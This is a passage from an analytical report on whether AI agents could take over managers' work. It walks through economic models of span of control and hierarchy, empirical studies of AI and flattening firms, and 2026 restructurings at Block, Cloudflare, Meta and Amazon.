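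Being able to sue someone also doesn't mean the right person is paying attention. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A manager who must sign 200 AI decisions an hour is in that position. Suing her might satisfy somebody, but it would do little to improve the decisions. Holding the firm liable would make more sense, since it chose the software and set the number of cases she had to sign.

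Banerjee and Singh see accountability as one more risk that makes AI expensive, because a firm cannot punish an AI agent as it can an employee. On this view, better audits and clearer liability rules would gradually remove the obstacle. That seems right for shift swaps and small refunds, where the people affected mainly want mistakes put right. It is less convincing for dismissals, where the employee has an interest in being heard by someone who can still change the outcome, and making a director answer for the decision in court a year later does not give her that chance. She may know, for example, that the lateness records are wrong, or that her manager agreed to a later start while her father was ill.

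An AI agent could also ask a worker facing dismissal for her side of the story, and might do so more patiently than a busy manager. But if its records are wrong or its instructions ignore family illness, she needs someone with the authority to set them aside. That person does not have to make every decision, because an appeal would serve nearly the same purpose if a person could reverse the dismissal before it took effect. A later appeal is much less useful to a delivery rider who loses all income on the day the app closes the account.

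## Turning saved hours into fewer managers and layers

In the contact centre with ten teams, AI saved 176 hours of team leaders' time a week, but each leader still had 22.4 hours of work. The number of posts the firm could cut depends on how many people one leader could supervise. If each team has 12 people, the remaining work comes to about 1 hour 52 minutes per person, so a leader with a 40-hour week could supervise 21 people. The centre would then need six leaders for its 120 staff instead of ten.

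This calculation assumes that every extra person adds the same amount of work and that AI changes nothing else about the team. Economists whose models drop these assumptions disagree about whether AI widens the span of control, at least at first.

### Learning or asking

In Garicano's model of hierarchy, a firm can pay for workers who know more, or it can pay for a manager's time when they ask for help. Suppose a worker can solve a share *z* of problems alone, and that answering a question takes *h* times as long as a worker normally spends on a problem. The number of workers *n* that one full-time problem-solver can support is then given by

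*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1.

If workers solve 80% of problems themselves and a manager takes half as long to answer a question as a worker spends on a problem, one manager can support ten workers. If the workers learn to solve 90%, she can support 20. Halving the time per question would also let her support 20 if the workers' knowledge stayed the same, but it would probably fall. When questions take less of the manager's time, the firm has less reason to pay for knowledgeable workers, and less knowledgeable workers ask more questions.

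In a simple version of the model from *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), with the wages used in the paper's illustrations, cutting the time per question from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the share of problems that the firm wants workers to solve from 65% to 41%. The span narrows slightly, from 3.6 to 3.4 workers per manager. A further cut to 0.25 widens it to 5.0.

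Easier access to knowledge and easier communication should therefore affect firms differently. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with nurses and ambassadors. Better access to information lets nurses treat complaints that used to require a doctor. Ambassadors once could decide on war and peace, but now that they can easily reach their ministers, they mostly carry out instructions.

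Bloom and colleagues tested the idea on manufacturing firms in America and Europe. Where production workers had software for computer-aided design and manufacturing, they made more decisions themselves and plant managers had more direct reports. Plant managers had more freedom from headquarters where they had software that combines the firm's data on orders, stocks, staff and finance. Both groups had less freedom where firms had internal computer networks, which make communication easier, and the networks had no clear effect on plant managers' number of direct reports.

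Firms that delegate a lot might also buy different software, so these patterns could have another cause. Bloom and colleagues therefore used differences in software use that probably had little to do with management style. For example, firms were more likely to have business software if they were closer to the German birthplace of its leading supplier. The results were stronger when based on these differences.

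AI can shift decisions either to staff or to their boss. An assistant that tells a call handler how the refund policy applies to a customer is like the nurse's software. The handler decides more and asks less, so the leader can support more handlers. Software that summarises every call for the leader is more like the ambassador's telephone. She can easily find out what is going on, so she can decide things she used to leave to the handlers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the boss is more often informed, which reduces her subordinates' real authority. The summaries may not let her supervise more handlers, since she now has more to decide.

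Many products do both, so buying one does not commit a firm to either effect. Unlike the older software, the AI assistant can also approve the refund itself, in which case neither the handler nor the leader makes the decision.

### A limit on the span of control

Farach starts from the time that each direct report takes up. Let *c* be the coordination cost per report, as a share of the manager's working time. In the September 2026 version of the model,

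*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*).

Here *c*₀ is the share of a manager's working week that each report takes without AI, *K* is the amount of coordinating AI the firm has, and *γ* is how effective each unit of it is. The residual floor, *f*, is the part of that time that remains however good AI becomes, because a person must still decide. AI reduces only the rest, *c*₀ − *f*. Since the manager has one working week to divide among her reports, she can handle at most 1/*c* of them.

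Suppose *c*₀ is 0.125 and *f* is 0.05. In a 40-hour week, each direct report takes five hours of the manager's time without AI and can never take less than two. The manager starts with a span of 8. To reach 16, she has to cut the time per report to two and a half hours. Two of the original five hours are fixed, so AI has to cut the other three to half an hour, a sixth of what they were, which requires 1 + *γK* to be 6.

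The table applies this to a firm with 4,096 workers, in which managers at every level have the same span.

| Span | Hours per report | 1 + *γK* needed | 1 + *γK* needed if there were no floor | Managers | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 1 (no AI) | 1 | 585 | 4 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 375 | 4 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 273 | 3 |
| 19 | 2.1 | 28.5 | 2.4 | 229 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.0 | Out of reach | 2.5 | 217 | 3 |

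With a span of 8, the firm needs 512 managers for the workers, 64 for those managers, 8 above them and 1 at the top, for a total of 585. A useful shortcut is to divide the number of workers by one less than the span, which gives almost exactly the same total.

The first improvements in AI remove the most managers. Raising the span from 8 to 12 takes little AI and removes 210 managers, while raising it from 16 to 19 takes 18 times as much additional AI and removes only 44. The span cannot exceed 20, however much AI the firm adds. A firm can also lose many managers long before it loses a layer. At a span of 12, it has lost more than a third of its managers but still has four layers.

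Doubling the span from 8 to 16 removes 312 posts. Of these, 256 are first-line supervisors, because they are the most numerous. But the number of managers above them falls by 77%, from 73 to 17, while the number of supervisors falls by 50%. If spans widened equally at every level, middle managers would therefore be more likely than supervisors to lose their posts, even if AI were no better at middle management than at supervision. There is little reason to expect equal widening, though, because people who manage managers may spend more of their time than supervisors do on disputes and plans that AI cannot shorten.

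The formula also gives the largest team a manager can handle, which may not be the best size for the firm. In Farach's model, a team at that limit loses half of its effective labour to coordination, so a firm might prefer smaller teams even if it has to pay for more managers.

### Nobody has measured the floor

The limit of 20 comes entirely from the assumption that *f* is 0.05. Farach says the model assumes the floors rather than estimating them from data. If the floor were 0.02, or 48 minutes a week per report, the limit would be 50, and the firm would need 85 managers with unlimited AI. If it were 0.10, or four hours, the limit would be 10 and the firm would need 457. So we can't tell from the model whether AI would eventually remove a fifth of this firm's managers or nearly all of them.

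Farach's floor consists of consequential decisions at points where the work could go in different directions and the firm cannot cheaply try the alternatives first. An example is an editor's decision about whether to run a contested story. The floor excludes decisions the firm can test in advance, like the choice between two call scripts.

Rare decisions, even very important ones, add little to the minimum time a manager must spend on each employee. Suppose a manager spends 20 hours on each possible dismissal, and one employee in twenty faces dismissal in a given year. That averages one hour per employee per year, so a manager who works 1,800 hours a year and does nothing else could supervise 1,800 people. Laws that require a person to decide on dismissals would therefore hardly limit how many people a manager can supervise by themselves. A minimum of two hours a week would have to come from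 frequent work, such as coaching or handling difficult customer complaints, and AI may be able to help with those.

Some duties, such as preparing a budget or attending the managers' meeting, take the same time whatever the size of the team. If these take a fifth of the manager's week, the limit in the example falls from 20 to 16. Without a floor, the span would still widen despite these duties, but more slowly.

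A firm could measure its own floor by recording how long managers spend on such decisions for each direct report, before and after it automates the routine work. Farach points out that the firm would have to decide in advance which decisions count. Otherwise it could call any remaining work the floor, and the theory would always appear to be right. The firm would also have to account for the fact that it tends to give its best managers the hardest teams.

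Managers may also differ in how much they gain from AI. In one of Farach's simulations, all managers have the same floor, but the skilled ones benefit much more from each unit of AI. All managers eventually reach the same span, so the skilled ones have larger spans only during the transition, which can be extremely long. To get within 1% of the limit, the least skilled manager needs several hundred thousand times as much AI as the simulation's main runs cover. A firm that merged teams early would probably give the larger teams to managers already good at using AI.

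### Why spans could narrow first

In Farach's model more AI always widens the span, but Xu and colleagues conclude that the span first narrows and only later widens. The firm in their model has workers and experts, and the experts represent middle managers, who handle exceptions and check quality. AI does the easiest tasks but gets some of them wrong, and its mistakes look just like correct answers. Workers therefore check everything it produces and redo what is wrong, so they must be able to do any task that AI does.

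The table applies their formulas to a firm with enough work for 100 people. It uses the costs from one of their illustrations and assumes AI gets 10% of its tasks wrong.

| Share of tasks AI does | Workers | Share of tasks a worker could do | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 41% | 29.7 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 79 | 51% | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 69 | 60% | 20.0 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 58 | 80% | 10.0 | 5.8 |

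At first, AI takes over easy tasks that workers would never have asked an expert about. The firm needs fewer workers, but most of the difficult questions remain, so there are slightly fewer workers for each expert. Later, AI does harder tasks, and the firm has to hire workers who know enough to check its work. Those workers rarely need to ask anyone, so the number of experts falls quickly.

The span narrows only slightly in this example, and the number of experts falls throughout, so a narrower span doesn't have to mean that the firm needs more managers. The result also depends partly on what the models count. Farach keeps the workforce fixed and asks how many people a manager can handle. Xu and colleagues let AI replace workers but don't count it in the span. If we counted AI agents as reports, as the definition used here does, the span could widen from the start. For a contact centre, where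 AI could take over many of the calls, leaders per thousand calls would be a better measure than handlers per leader.

Xu and colleagues also study three other uses of AI: helping workers with their tasks, answering workers' questions before they reach an expert, and helping experts answer faster. In each case, the firm responds by hiring less knowledgeable workers, who bring more questions to the experts. The span therefore narrows at first here too, and demand for senior people may rise. A firm that dismissed its experienced managers as soon as it bought the software could have nobody with time to handle the exceptions.

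Much of this depends on the assumption that people check every output. If an agent's confidence is a good guide to when it is right, people can check only the doubtful cases, and workers no longer need to know how to do everything the AI does. The number of experts would then fall more slowly at high levels of automation, because less knowledgeable workers would still have questions for them.

### Where AI sits in the hierarchy

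Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show that the effect of AI agents on managers depends on whether firms use the agents as workers who need help or as the helpers. In their model, less knowledgeable people become workers, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help with problems the workers can't handle. All AI agents have the same level of knowledge, and firms can run as many as they can pay for.

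If AI can handle only about the same problems as a typical worker, it lowers the cost of routine work. Demand for solvers then rises, and some workers become solvers. If AI can handle the problems that solvers do, it lowers the cost of help instead, and the least knowledgeable solvers move into routine work.

Spans also change, and in the first case some narrow while others widen. The most knowledgeable solvers have narrower spans because they used to help the best workers, who seldom needed it, and now help less knowledgeable AI agents, which need help more often. The figures in one of Ide and Talamàs's illustrations imply that the top solver goes from supporting about 8.5 people to about 3.5 AI agents. The solvers who used to help the least knowledgeable workers now help better workers, so their spans widen. When AI is advanced enough to be a solver, every person who remains a solver has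 a wider span than before.

A firm that puts its best managers in charge of mediocre AI agents might therefore see those managers' spans shrink, though the same managers could supervise many more agents a few years later if the agents improve. In Garicano's model, if answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem, a manager can support about 3.5 agents that solve 42.5% of problems, or about 13 that solve 85%.

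Ide and Talamàs also compare AI agents that do the work themselves with AI that can only give advice. AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. Total output is higher when AI can also work alone, and most of the gain goes to the people who know the most. Limiting AI to the advisory steps would therefore protect some workers but reduce total output.

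Nobody becomes unemployed in the main model, because it assumes there is always more work than people and AI agents can do. In an extension where computing power is so plentiful that the work runs out, everyone who knows less than AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems AI can't solve.

The model also ranks everyone on a single scale, so a person who helps an AI agent knows everything it knows and more. Real managers and AI systems have different strengths, and *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) allows for this. In that paper's model, a person can be more likely to succeed on problems AI has failed to solve than on problems in general, because AI has already solved the ones that don't suit her. A team leader who is worse than AI at most of her tasks might therefore still be the right person to handle its failures.

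### Better at tasks or better at working together

Imas and colleagues separate two kinds of ability that "better AI" usually lumps together. Competence is skill at the firm's tasks, such as coding and writing. Coordination, in their model, is the ability to work well with others, and it determines how well productivity holds up as the firm grows. In a larger firm, people can specialise more, but each of them also has more colleagues to keep up with. The size at which output per worker is highest is

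*m*\* = *φ* / (1 − *y*\*) − 1.

Here *y*\* is the average coordination ability of everyone in the firm, human or AI, and *φ* measures how much the firm gains from dividing up the work. Imas and colleagues set *φ* to 1.75. With a coordination ability of 0.75, like that of their coders and writers, the best firm size is six members. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Competence does not appear in the formula because making every member twice as good at their tasks doubles output at every firm size, which leaves the best size unchanged.

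Once average coordination passes 1, a bigger firm is always more productive, which removes the limit that Coase's theory places on firm size. Hadfield and Koh give reasons to think this could happen. People communicate slowly and know things they cannot put into words, whereas AI agents can pass information to each other almost instantly. A firm could also copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. If agents became good at transferring skills between fields, the same firm might expand into many industries.

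Limits outside the firm would still remain, and Imas and colleagues mention regulation, competition between AI providers and shortages of capacity. Current AI also seems to be well below the threshold. They cite Ord's estimate that doubling the number of agents in a team raises output by only about 40% to 60%, though the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

### What happens to the coordinators

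The example with six coders, six writers and two coordinators shows why the distinction matters for managers. The coordinators are bad at coding and writing, but their coordination ability is 0.97. Imas and colleagues calculate everyone's pay for several kinds of AI, in units of the cost of running one copy of the AI. Anyone who stays out of these firms gets 0.25 units.

| AI in the economy | Coordinators' pay | Coders' and writers' pay | Coordinators with jobs |
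|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 4.15 | Both |
| Matches the average person at tasks and coordination | 1.30 | 2.90 | Both |
| Far better at tasks, average at coordination | 0.48 | 0.39 | Both |
| Average at tasks, far better at coordination | 0.25 | 0.41 | About half of their time |
| Better at both | 0.25 | 0.27 | None |

The third and fourth rows are alternatives, because AI might improve mainly at tasks or mainly at coordination. The coordinators' pay would not fall to 0.48 before some of them lost their jobs.

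When AI improves at tasks, everyone's pay falls, but coordinators come to earn more than specialists. This follows from the formula for a coordinator's pay in an AI firm, which is her task skill divided by the AI's, plus her advantage in coordination multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the size of the firm. In the third row, the first part is 1/12, or 0.08. The second part is the gap between her coordination skill of 0.97 and the AI's 0.78, multiplied by about 2.1, which gives 0.39 and brings the total to 0.48.

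Better task skills in the AI shrink only the first part, which was never worth much for a coordinator. Each copy also becomes more productive, so coordinating the copies adds more output. Specialists don't gain in this way, because they offer task skill and the AI now has more of it. If the AI's coordination ability reached 0.97, the second part would disappear. The coordinator would then be worth only 0.08 to the firm, less than the 0.25 she could get elsewhere.

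So while AI is good at tasks but poor at teamwork, a human manager may become more valuable relative to the people she manages. Once AI learns to coordinate, she may lose her job before they do. In the last row, where AI is better at both, all the coders and writers still have jobs because they sell to a small market, where the giant AI firm's scale gives it little advantage.

The pay figures look worse than they are in one respect, because prices fall a lot when AI is cheap and skilled. In the large market, the price of what these firms produce drops from 0.30 without AI to about 0.028 in the third row. A coordinator's pay of 0.48 therefore buys about twice as much of that product as 2.41 did before, though this does little to help her pay for other things, such as rent.

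Imas and colleagues repeatedly stress that these numbers illustrate a model and are not forecasts. They call their formula for output "a little 'ad hoc'", and they chose the skills, prices and market sizes. Real managers also do more than raise a firm's average coordination ability. They assign work and dismiss people, but the model has no bosses or reporting lines. Its most useful lesson is that, to find out whether its managers' jobs are safe, a firm should test how well AI agents work in teams, because scores on individual tasks could rise for years without making coordinators redundant.

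### Losing jobs without anyone replacing a manager

All the calculations about spans concern a firm that reorganises itself, but people can also lose their jobs because their employer loses its customers to a firm run by AI. Imas and colleagues compare these two ways of losing a job in a variant of their example where people can earn 1 elsewhere instead of 0.25. The coordinators have already lost their jobs in both cases, so only the coders and writers still have jobs to lose.

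In the first case, AI is already good at coordination and slowly gets better at tasks. One firm employs both people and AI, and gradually reduces its human specialists from about 4.6 to none. In the second case, AI's task skills stay the same while its coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination ability reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper than firms made up of people, and all twelve jobs disappear at once.

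The AI firms win the second contest even though their competence at the tasks is only 4, compared with 5 for a balanced team of coders and writers. They work best with about eleven members, while the human firms work best with six, and the larger size makes up for the lower skill.

Firms would find it hard to see a sudden loss of this kind coming, because their spans and layers might not change at all before their customers leave. The costs of AI-run competitors would be a better warning sign, and for now those costs are high in the few businesses that have disclosed them. Andon Labs' shop and café both lose money. A firm that keeps a human manager for every ten people because the law requires it or its staff demand it would also have to worry about competitors that employ nobody, since they would face no demands from staff and the laws on dismissal and monitoring would hardly affect them.

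## Checking the estimate against what firms have done

If AI can take over managers' work, firms that use more AI should end up with fewer managers or layers of management. Researchers have looked for this in employees' résumés, job adverts and the activity records of software developers. Several large companies have also removed managers and mentioned AI when explaining why. The research is better evidence about causes than these recent company announcements, from which it is hard to tell what AI contributed. But nearly all of the research data come from before firms used AI agents.

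### Layers and job titles in large firms

American companies don't have to publish their organisation charts, so Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, inferred layers from how people move between jobs. If a firm's analysts often become associates but its associates hardly ever become analysts, the method ranks associates higher. It puts two roles in the same layer if people move between them in both directions. Ewens and Giroud applied the method to more than 3,100 US public companies from 2016 to 2023, using the online résumés of 7 million employees, and found an average of ten layers.

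For 1,491 of the firms, the researchers compared changes in the number of layers with changes in the share of job adverts that asked for AI skills. They adjusted for firm size and for anything that affected all firms in the same year. When the share of AI adverts rose by one percentage point, the number of layers fell by about 0.6%. For a firm with ten layers, that is about 0.06 of a layer, so losing a whole layer would take a rise of about 17 points. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so the true effect could well be zero.

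A layer in this data is a group of jobs of similar rank, so a firm could lose one by merging "analyst" and "senior analyst" without losing any managers. The count also depends heavily on the data. In a revised version, which covers 18.1 million employees at 3,454 firms, Ewens and Giroud report an average of six layers instead of ten. They still find that firms flatten after adopting AI, but they also find that firms facing greater competitive threats have flatter hierarchies. Competition might therefore lead a firm both to hire AI specialists and to cut layers, even if neither caused the other.

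*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) uses résumés to compare public firms outside the technology sector in 2010 and 2018. It measures a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a 1.6% rise in the share of junior staff, a 0.8% fall in the share of middle managers and a 0.7% fall in the share of senior managers. The three changes add up to nearly zero, so they appear to be percentage points of the whole workforce.

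The number of managers can rise even as their share of staff falls, because firms that invested in AI also tended to grow. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are middle managers. If it grows to 1,100 employees and the share of middle managers falls from 20% to 19.2%, it ends up with 211 of them, and it is flatter because it hired mostly junior staff.

The case that AI caused the change is somewhat stronger here. Babina and colleagues got similar results when they used only the differences in AI investment that came from how easily firms could find people with AI skills. A firm's hierarchy in 2010 also did not predict how much it later invested in AI, which makes it less likely that firms invested because they were already flattening their hierarchies. But AI in those years mostly meant systems that made predictions from data, and those systems could not have run a team meeting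 or followed up on a late report.

### When people need less managing

A technology can let each manager supervise more people, and it can also reduce how much supervision people need. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* tests the second possibility by studying software such as Jira and Smartsheet, which lets a team see who is doing what and when it is due. The study covers 3,017 US public firms from 2010 to 2019 and compares firms that adopted such software with firms that had not, before and after adoption.

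After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by 3.2%, for instance from 10% to about 9.7%. Job adverts for non-managers also mentioned skills for working without close direction 5% to 7% more often, which fits with people needing less supervision. The comparison rules out many other causes, but firms chose when to adopt the software, so a firm that already planned to have fewer managers might have bought it for that reason.

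This result isn't directly comparable with the finding about layers, because a firm can reduce either its number of managers or its number of layers without reducing the other. For example, two firms can each have ten employees, five of them managers. In one, four managers report to the fifth, which makes two layers of managers. In the other, the five managers form a single chain, which makes five layers.

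*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), a study of open-source software developers, has the best design for identifying cause and effect. GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, gave maintainers of highly ranked projects free access to Copilot, its tool that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub kept the ranking formula and the cut-off secret, so developers just above and just below the cut-off should have differed only in access. The study compared these two groups over the two years from July 2022.

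Coding's share of activity was 5.4 percentage points higher for developers with free access, and project management's share was 10 points lower. Project management includes dealing with reported problems, assigning them to people and reviewing other developers' contributions. Developers without access worked with 22 people, and those with access worked with 17 fewer. The effects on coding and project management were strongest in the first year, then shrank and levelled off. They were similar for developers who used a company email address, so they may hold inside firms too.

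However, the size of the effect is hard to explain. Near the cut-off, free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot only from about 10% to about 16%. Project management made up about 40% of activity, so even if all 16% had given it up completely, its average share would have fallen by only 6 or 7 points. Some of the 10-point drop probably has another cause. Developers who never used Copilot may, for example, have had fewer problems to deal with because their colleagues used it.

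Copilot also did no management work, such as assigning problems or reviewing contributions. It mostly seems to have answered questions that developers would otherwise have asked each other, much as an assistant that explains the refund policy saves a call handler from asking the team leader. The study is therefore evidence that AI can reduce the need for coordination, but it does not show whether an AI agent could take over the coordination that remains.

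| Technology | Years | Measured change | Evidence that the technology caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring for AI skills | 2016–2023 | 0.6% fewer layers for each extra percentage point of AI job adverts | Weak, because other changes at the same firm could explain it |
| Employing people with AI skills | 2010–2018 | Middle managers' share down by 0.8 for a typical difference in investment | Moderate |
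| Collaboration software | 2010–2019 | Managers' share down by 3.2% | Moderate |
| GitHub Copilot | 2022–2024 | Project management down by 10 points of developers' activity | Fairly strong for the direction, weaker for the size |

All four studies fit the prediction that firms become flatter when knowledge is easier to get and work is easier to coordinate, but the changes inside firms are small. None of the studies tests AI agents that assign work, check on its progress and approve the result.

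### What four companies said and did

In February 2026 Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 jobs, or 40% of its staff according to Rogelberg's *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026). Chief executive Jack Dorsey's reasons were that the chain of command slowed down information and that he wanted fewer bosses, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). Block's essay "From Hierarchy to Intelligence" makes a similar case and claims directly that AI can take over the work managers do in a hierarchy.

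The claim cannot explain most of the job losses. A company with 10,000 employees and a span of 8 has about 1,250 managers. If Block was roughly like that, dismissing every manager would have accounted for less than a third of the 4,000 job losses. Most of the people who left must have had other jobs, which AI might have taken over or Block might have decided it didn't need.

In July, five months after the cuts, Block released Buzz, a workplace chat system in which AI agents have their own accounts and permissions. Agents can post messages, review code and start routine tasks there, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Block already had its own agent, called goose, but the timing of Buzz's release suggests that at least some of the coordination Block wanted AI to do was still only planned when the managers left.

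*Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that by August Dorsey was saying that Block developed and shipped products faster than before and that other businesses could copy it. Block's adjusted operating income rose by 92% to $923 million in the third quarter, but *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes almost all of the increase to lending through Cash App, so the results support Dorsey's claim less than they appear to.

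Block's gross profit rose by 22% to $3.23 billion, an increase of about $580 million, while its adjusted operating income rose by only about $440 million. The other costs counted in adjusted operating income must therefore have grown by about $140 million, even though Block had thousands fewer people to pay. Rising loan losses may account for much of this growth. Either way, the profits are weak evidence of whether the company runs better with fewer managers.

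Cloudflare, an internet security and network services company, cut about 20% of its workforce in the spring while reporting record revenue. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that most of those who left were "measurers". He included middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition, so we can't tell from his account how many managers Cloudflare removed. Internal auditors check other people's work, so the company may have reduced supervision in ways that a count of managers would miss.

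Prince also said that Cloudflare had a record number of open positions and was not trying to shrink. In October co-founder Michelle Zatlyn described AI agents as "an extension of our team" and said that thousands of employees could now build software. If so, Cloudflare's staff may need less help from specialists, but her remarks do not show that agents had taken over the work of the managers who left.

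Meta's most striking change is a new division for applied AI engineering, which has 50 employees for each manager, according to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a 40-hour week, that leaves a manager at most 48 minutes per employee. Meta designed the division to be flat from the start, so it may not have replaced any managers there, and experienced engineers may need little supervision with or without AI. Mark Zuckerberg had also begun to remove management layers in 2023, during what he called a "year of efficiency", before AI agents were in common use. The ratio shows that Meta is willing to try such a flat structure, but there are no results yet to show whether it works.

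At Amazon, too, the flattening started before anyone attributed it to AI. In September 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each major division to raise the number of non-managers per manager by at least 15% within about six months. He complained about bureaucracy and meetings held to prepare for other meetings. If a division had six non-managers per manager, the target would cut managers from about 143 to 127 per thousand employees. The division could reach it by dismissing managers, moving them into jobs with no direct reports, or hiring more junior staff.

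A year later Fortune (2025) described Amazon's removal of management layers as part of a push for an "AI-ready" structure. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources mentioned AI. Within days Jassy told investors that the main reason was the company's culture rather than money or AI, at least for the moment. Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026. In October Heather Zorn, one of its vice presidents, said the company judged its use of AI by adoption, engagement, time saved and above all revenue growth. Of these measures, only time saved could show whether AI was doing managers' work, and only if Amazon recorded it separately for managers.

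### Surveys and a forecast that is nearly due

In a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals, cited by Goldman, about 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. Many of these cuts probably came before AI agents could do much coordinating, since Korn Ferry was already reporting the decline of middle management in 2025 (Tilo, 2026, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*).

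The 41% is a share of employees, which could differ greatly from the share of firms. Suppose one firm has 10,000 employees and 99 others have 100 each. If only the large firm removes a layer, and all its employees know it did, about half of all employees will report fewer layers even though 99% of firms have not changed.

One could check the survey against résumés. If 41% of firms lost a layer in one year and none added any, the average number of layers would fall by 0.4. Ewens and Giroud found that a firm's layers change little over time, so such a rapid fall seems unlikely, but their data end in 2023 and cannot rule it out for later years.

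In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle-management positions. With less than a month to go, the prediction looks very unlikely to come true. If those organisations had an average number of middle managers, at least a tenth of all middle-management jobs would disappear, which should be easy to see in employment statistics. In June Goldman described the flattening as "far from mainstream" and concentrated in companies with advanced digital systems.

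Many business leaders still talk about the change as something in the future. In a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, which Tilo reported in October, 38% expected AI adoption to bring fewer middle managers and 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders. The two-point gap is too small to support the theory that middle managers are the most at risk. Only 4% expected cuts among top executives, though leaders may not be good judges of the risk to their own jobs.

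### Fewer managers or busier ones

A firm can remove managers without AI doing any of their work if it reassigns their staff to the remaining managers. According to Lichtenberg, the average American manager now has 12 direct reports, nearly double the number in 2013. Much of that period was before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started the trend. The average can also be 12 when most teams are much smaller, for example if nine managers have 6 direct reports each and a tenth has 66.

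Doubling a manager's direct reports halves the time she has for each of them. AI may now do the work she no longer has time for, or employees may need less help, as the developers with Copilot did. She may also work longer hours, or the work may not get done. The organisation chart doesn't show which of these happened.

Managers seem to be absorbing a good deal of it. Lichtenberg reports a Gartner survey in which 75% of human resources leaders thought managers were overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. He also argues that coaching and mentoring are the first things managers drop when their teams double. Coaching is easy to drop because the harm appears slowly. Contact-centre staff would notice within days if their leader stopped writing the rota, but without coaching they may just improve less over the next year.

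To find out which of these has happened, a firm would need records from before and after it enlarged its teams. If AI is doing managers' work, their hours on scheduling and reporting should fall while their coaching time per person holds steady. If managers are simply busier, their total hours will rise or their coaching time per person will shrink. Slower answers to complaints would be another warning sign. If employees take fewer questions to their manager, that is harder to interpret, because they may have found the answers elsewhere or given up asking.

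### Telling the explanations apart

A company that says it is adopting a flatter structure because of AI may have other reasons, such as wanting to cut costs or having hired too many people during the pandemic. Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 four years later, so even after cutting 4,000 jobs it remained larger than before the pandemic.

Companies also have to pay for AI. Rogelberg puts the expected investment in AI at more than $730 billion in 2026 and describes the reorganisations as partly a way to justify the spending. In that case, spending on AI causes the job losses even though AI can't do the jobs. Finally, AI may be an excuse for the cuts, since chief executives would usually rather tell investors that their company is ahead in AI than that they hired badly.

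These explanations predict different things, which researchers could check.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI does managers' work | Managers spend less time on routine coordination before the cuts, and the departments that use AI agents most lose the most managers |
| Cost cutting | Cuts follow weak profits or rising costs, and departments that hardly use AI lose just as many managers |
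| Over-hiring | The largest cuts come where staff numbers grew most during the pandemic |
| Paying for AI | Cuts depend on the size of the firm's AI bill, whichever departments use the AI |
| AI as an excuse | The firm made little use of AI for coordination before the cuts, and later rehires managers or gives the work to contractors |

More than one explanation can be true of the same firm. A firm that hired too many managers in 2021 may have kept them until AI gave it a reason to reorganise. Cloudflare's record revenue makes financial trouble a less likely explanation, but the company could still have wanted higher profits.

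No public data set seems to contain everything these checks need. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which analyses records from the business version of ChatGPT, recommends linking such records to measures of organisational change. For managers, that would mean combining records of AI use with calendars, reporting lines and the reasons people left. Job adverts alone would not be enough, because a firm can advertise for AI engineers without giving its team leaders any AI tools.

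Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because the two groups differed beforehand. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) shows that among firms whose work was exposed to generative AI, those with more technical skill and managerial capacity in 2022 were more likely to adopt it. If these firms also started with more managers, they might have cut more of them than other firms did, even without AI.

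An experiment could avoid this problem. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Microsoft and 56 large firms randomly chose which workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant separate from GitHub Copilot. This is a good way to learn how an assistant changes an individual's week. It is less useful for studying management layers, because workers with and without the assistant may report to the same manager, and a firm cannot remove that manager for only some of the team.

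To test whether agents can replace managers, a firm would have to assign whole departments at random. It could give coordinating agents to some of them, keep every manager in post for several months, and record how much of the managers' work disappeared. After that, it would merge teams in some of the departments and check whether results got worse. A company that reorganises everywhere at once, as Block did, has no unchanged departments to compare against.

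## Ranking the roles by how soon AI could take them over

Until a firm runs an experiment like that and publishes the results, we can only estimate the order from what makes a role easy or hard to hand over. In *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026), Paul Cheek of MIT proposes asking whether a role needs a person's judgment or an AI agent's uptime. Most managers' jobs need some of both, so the answer would not tell us which ones AI could take over first. Scoring each role on several criteria is more informative.

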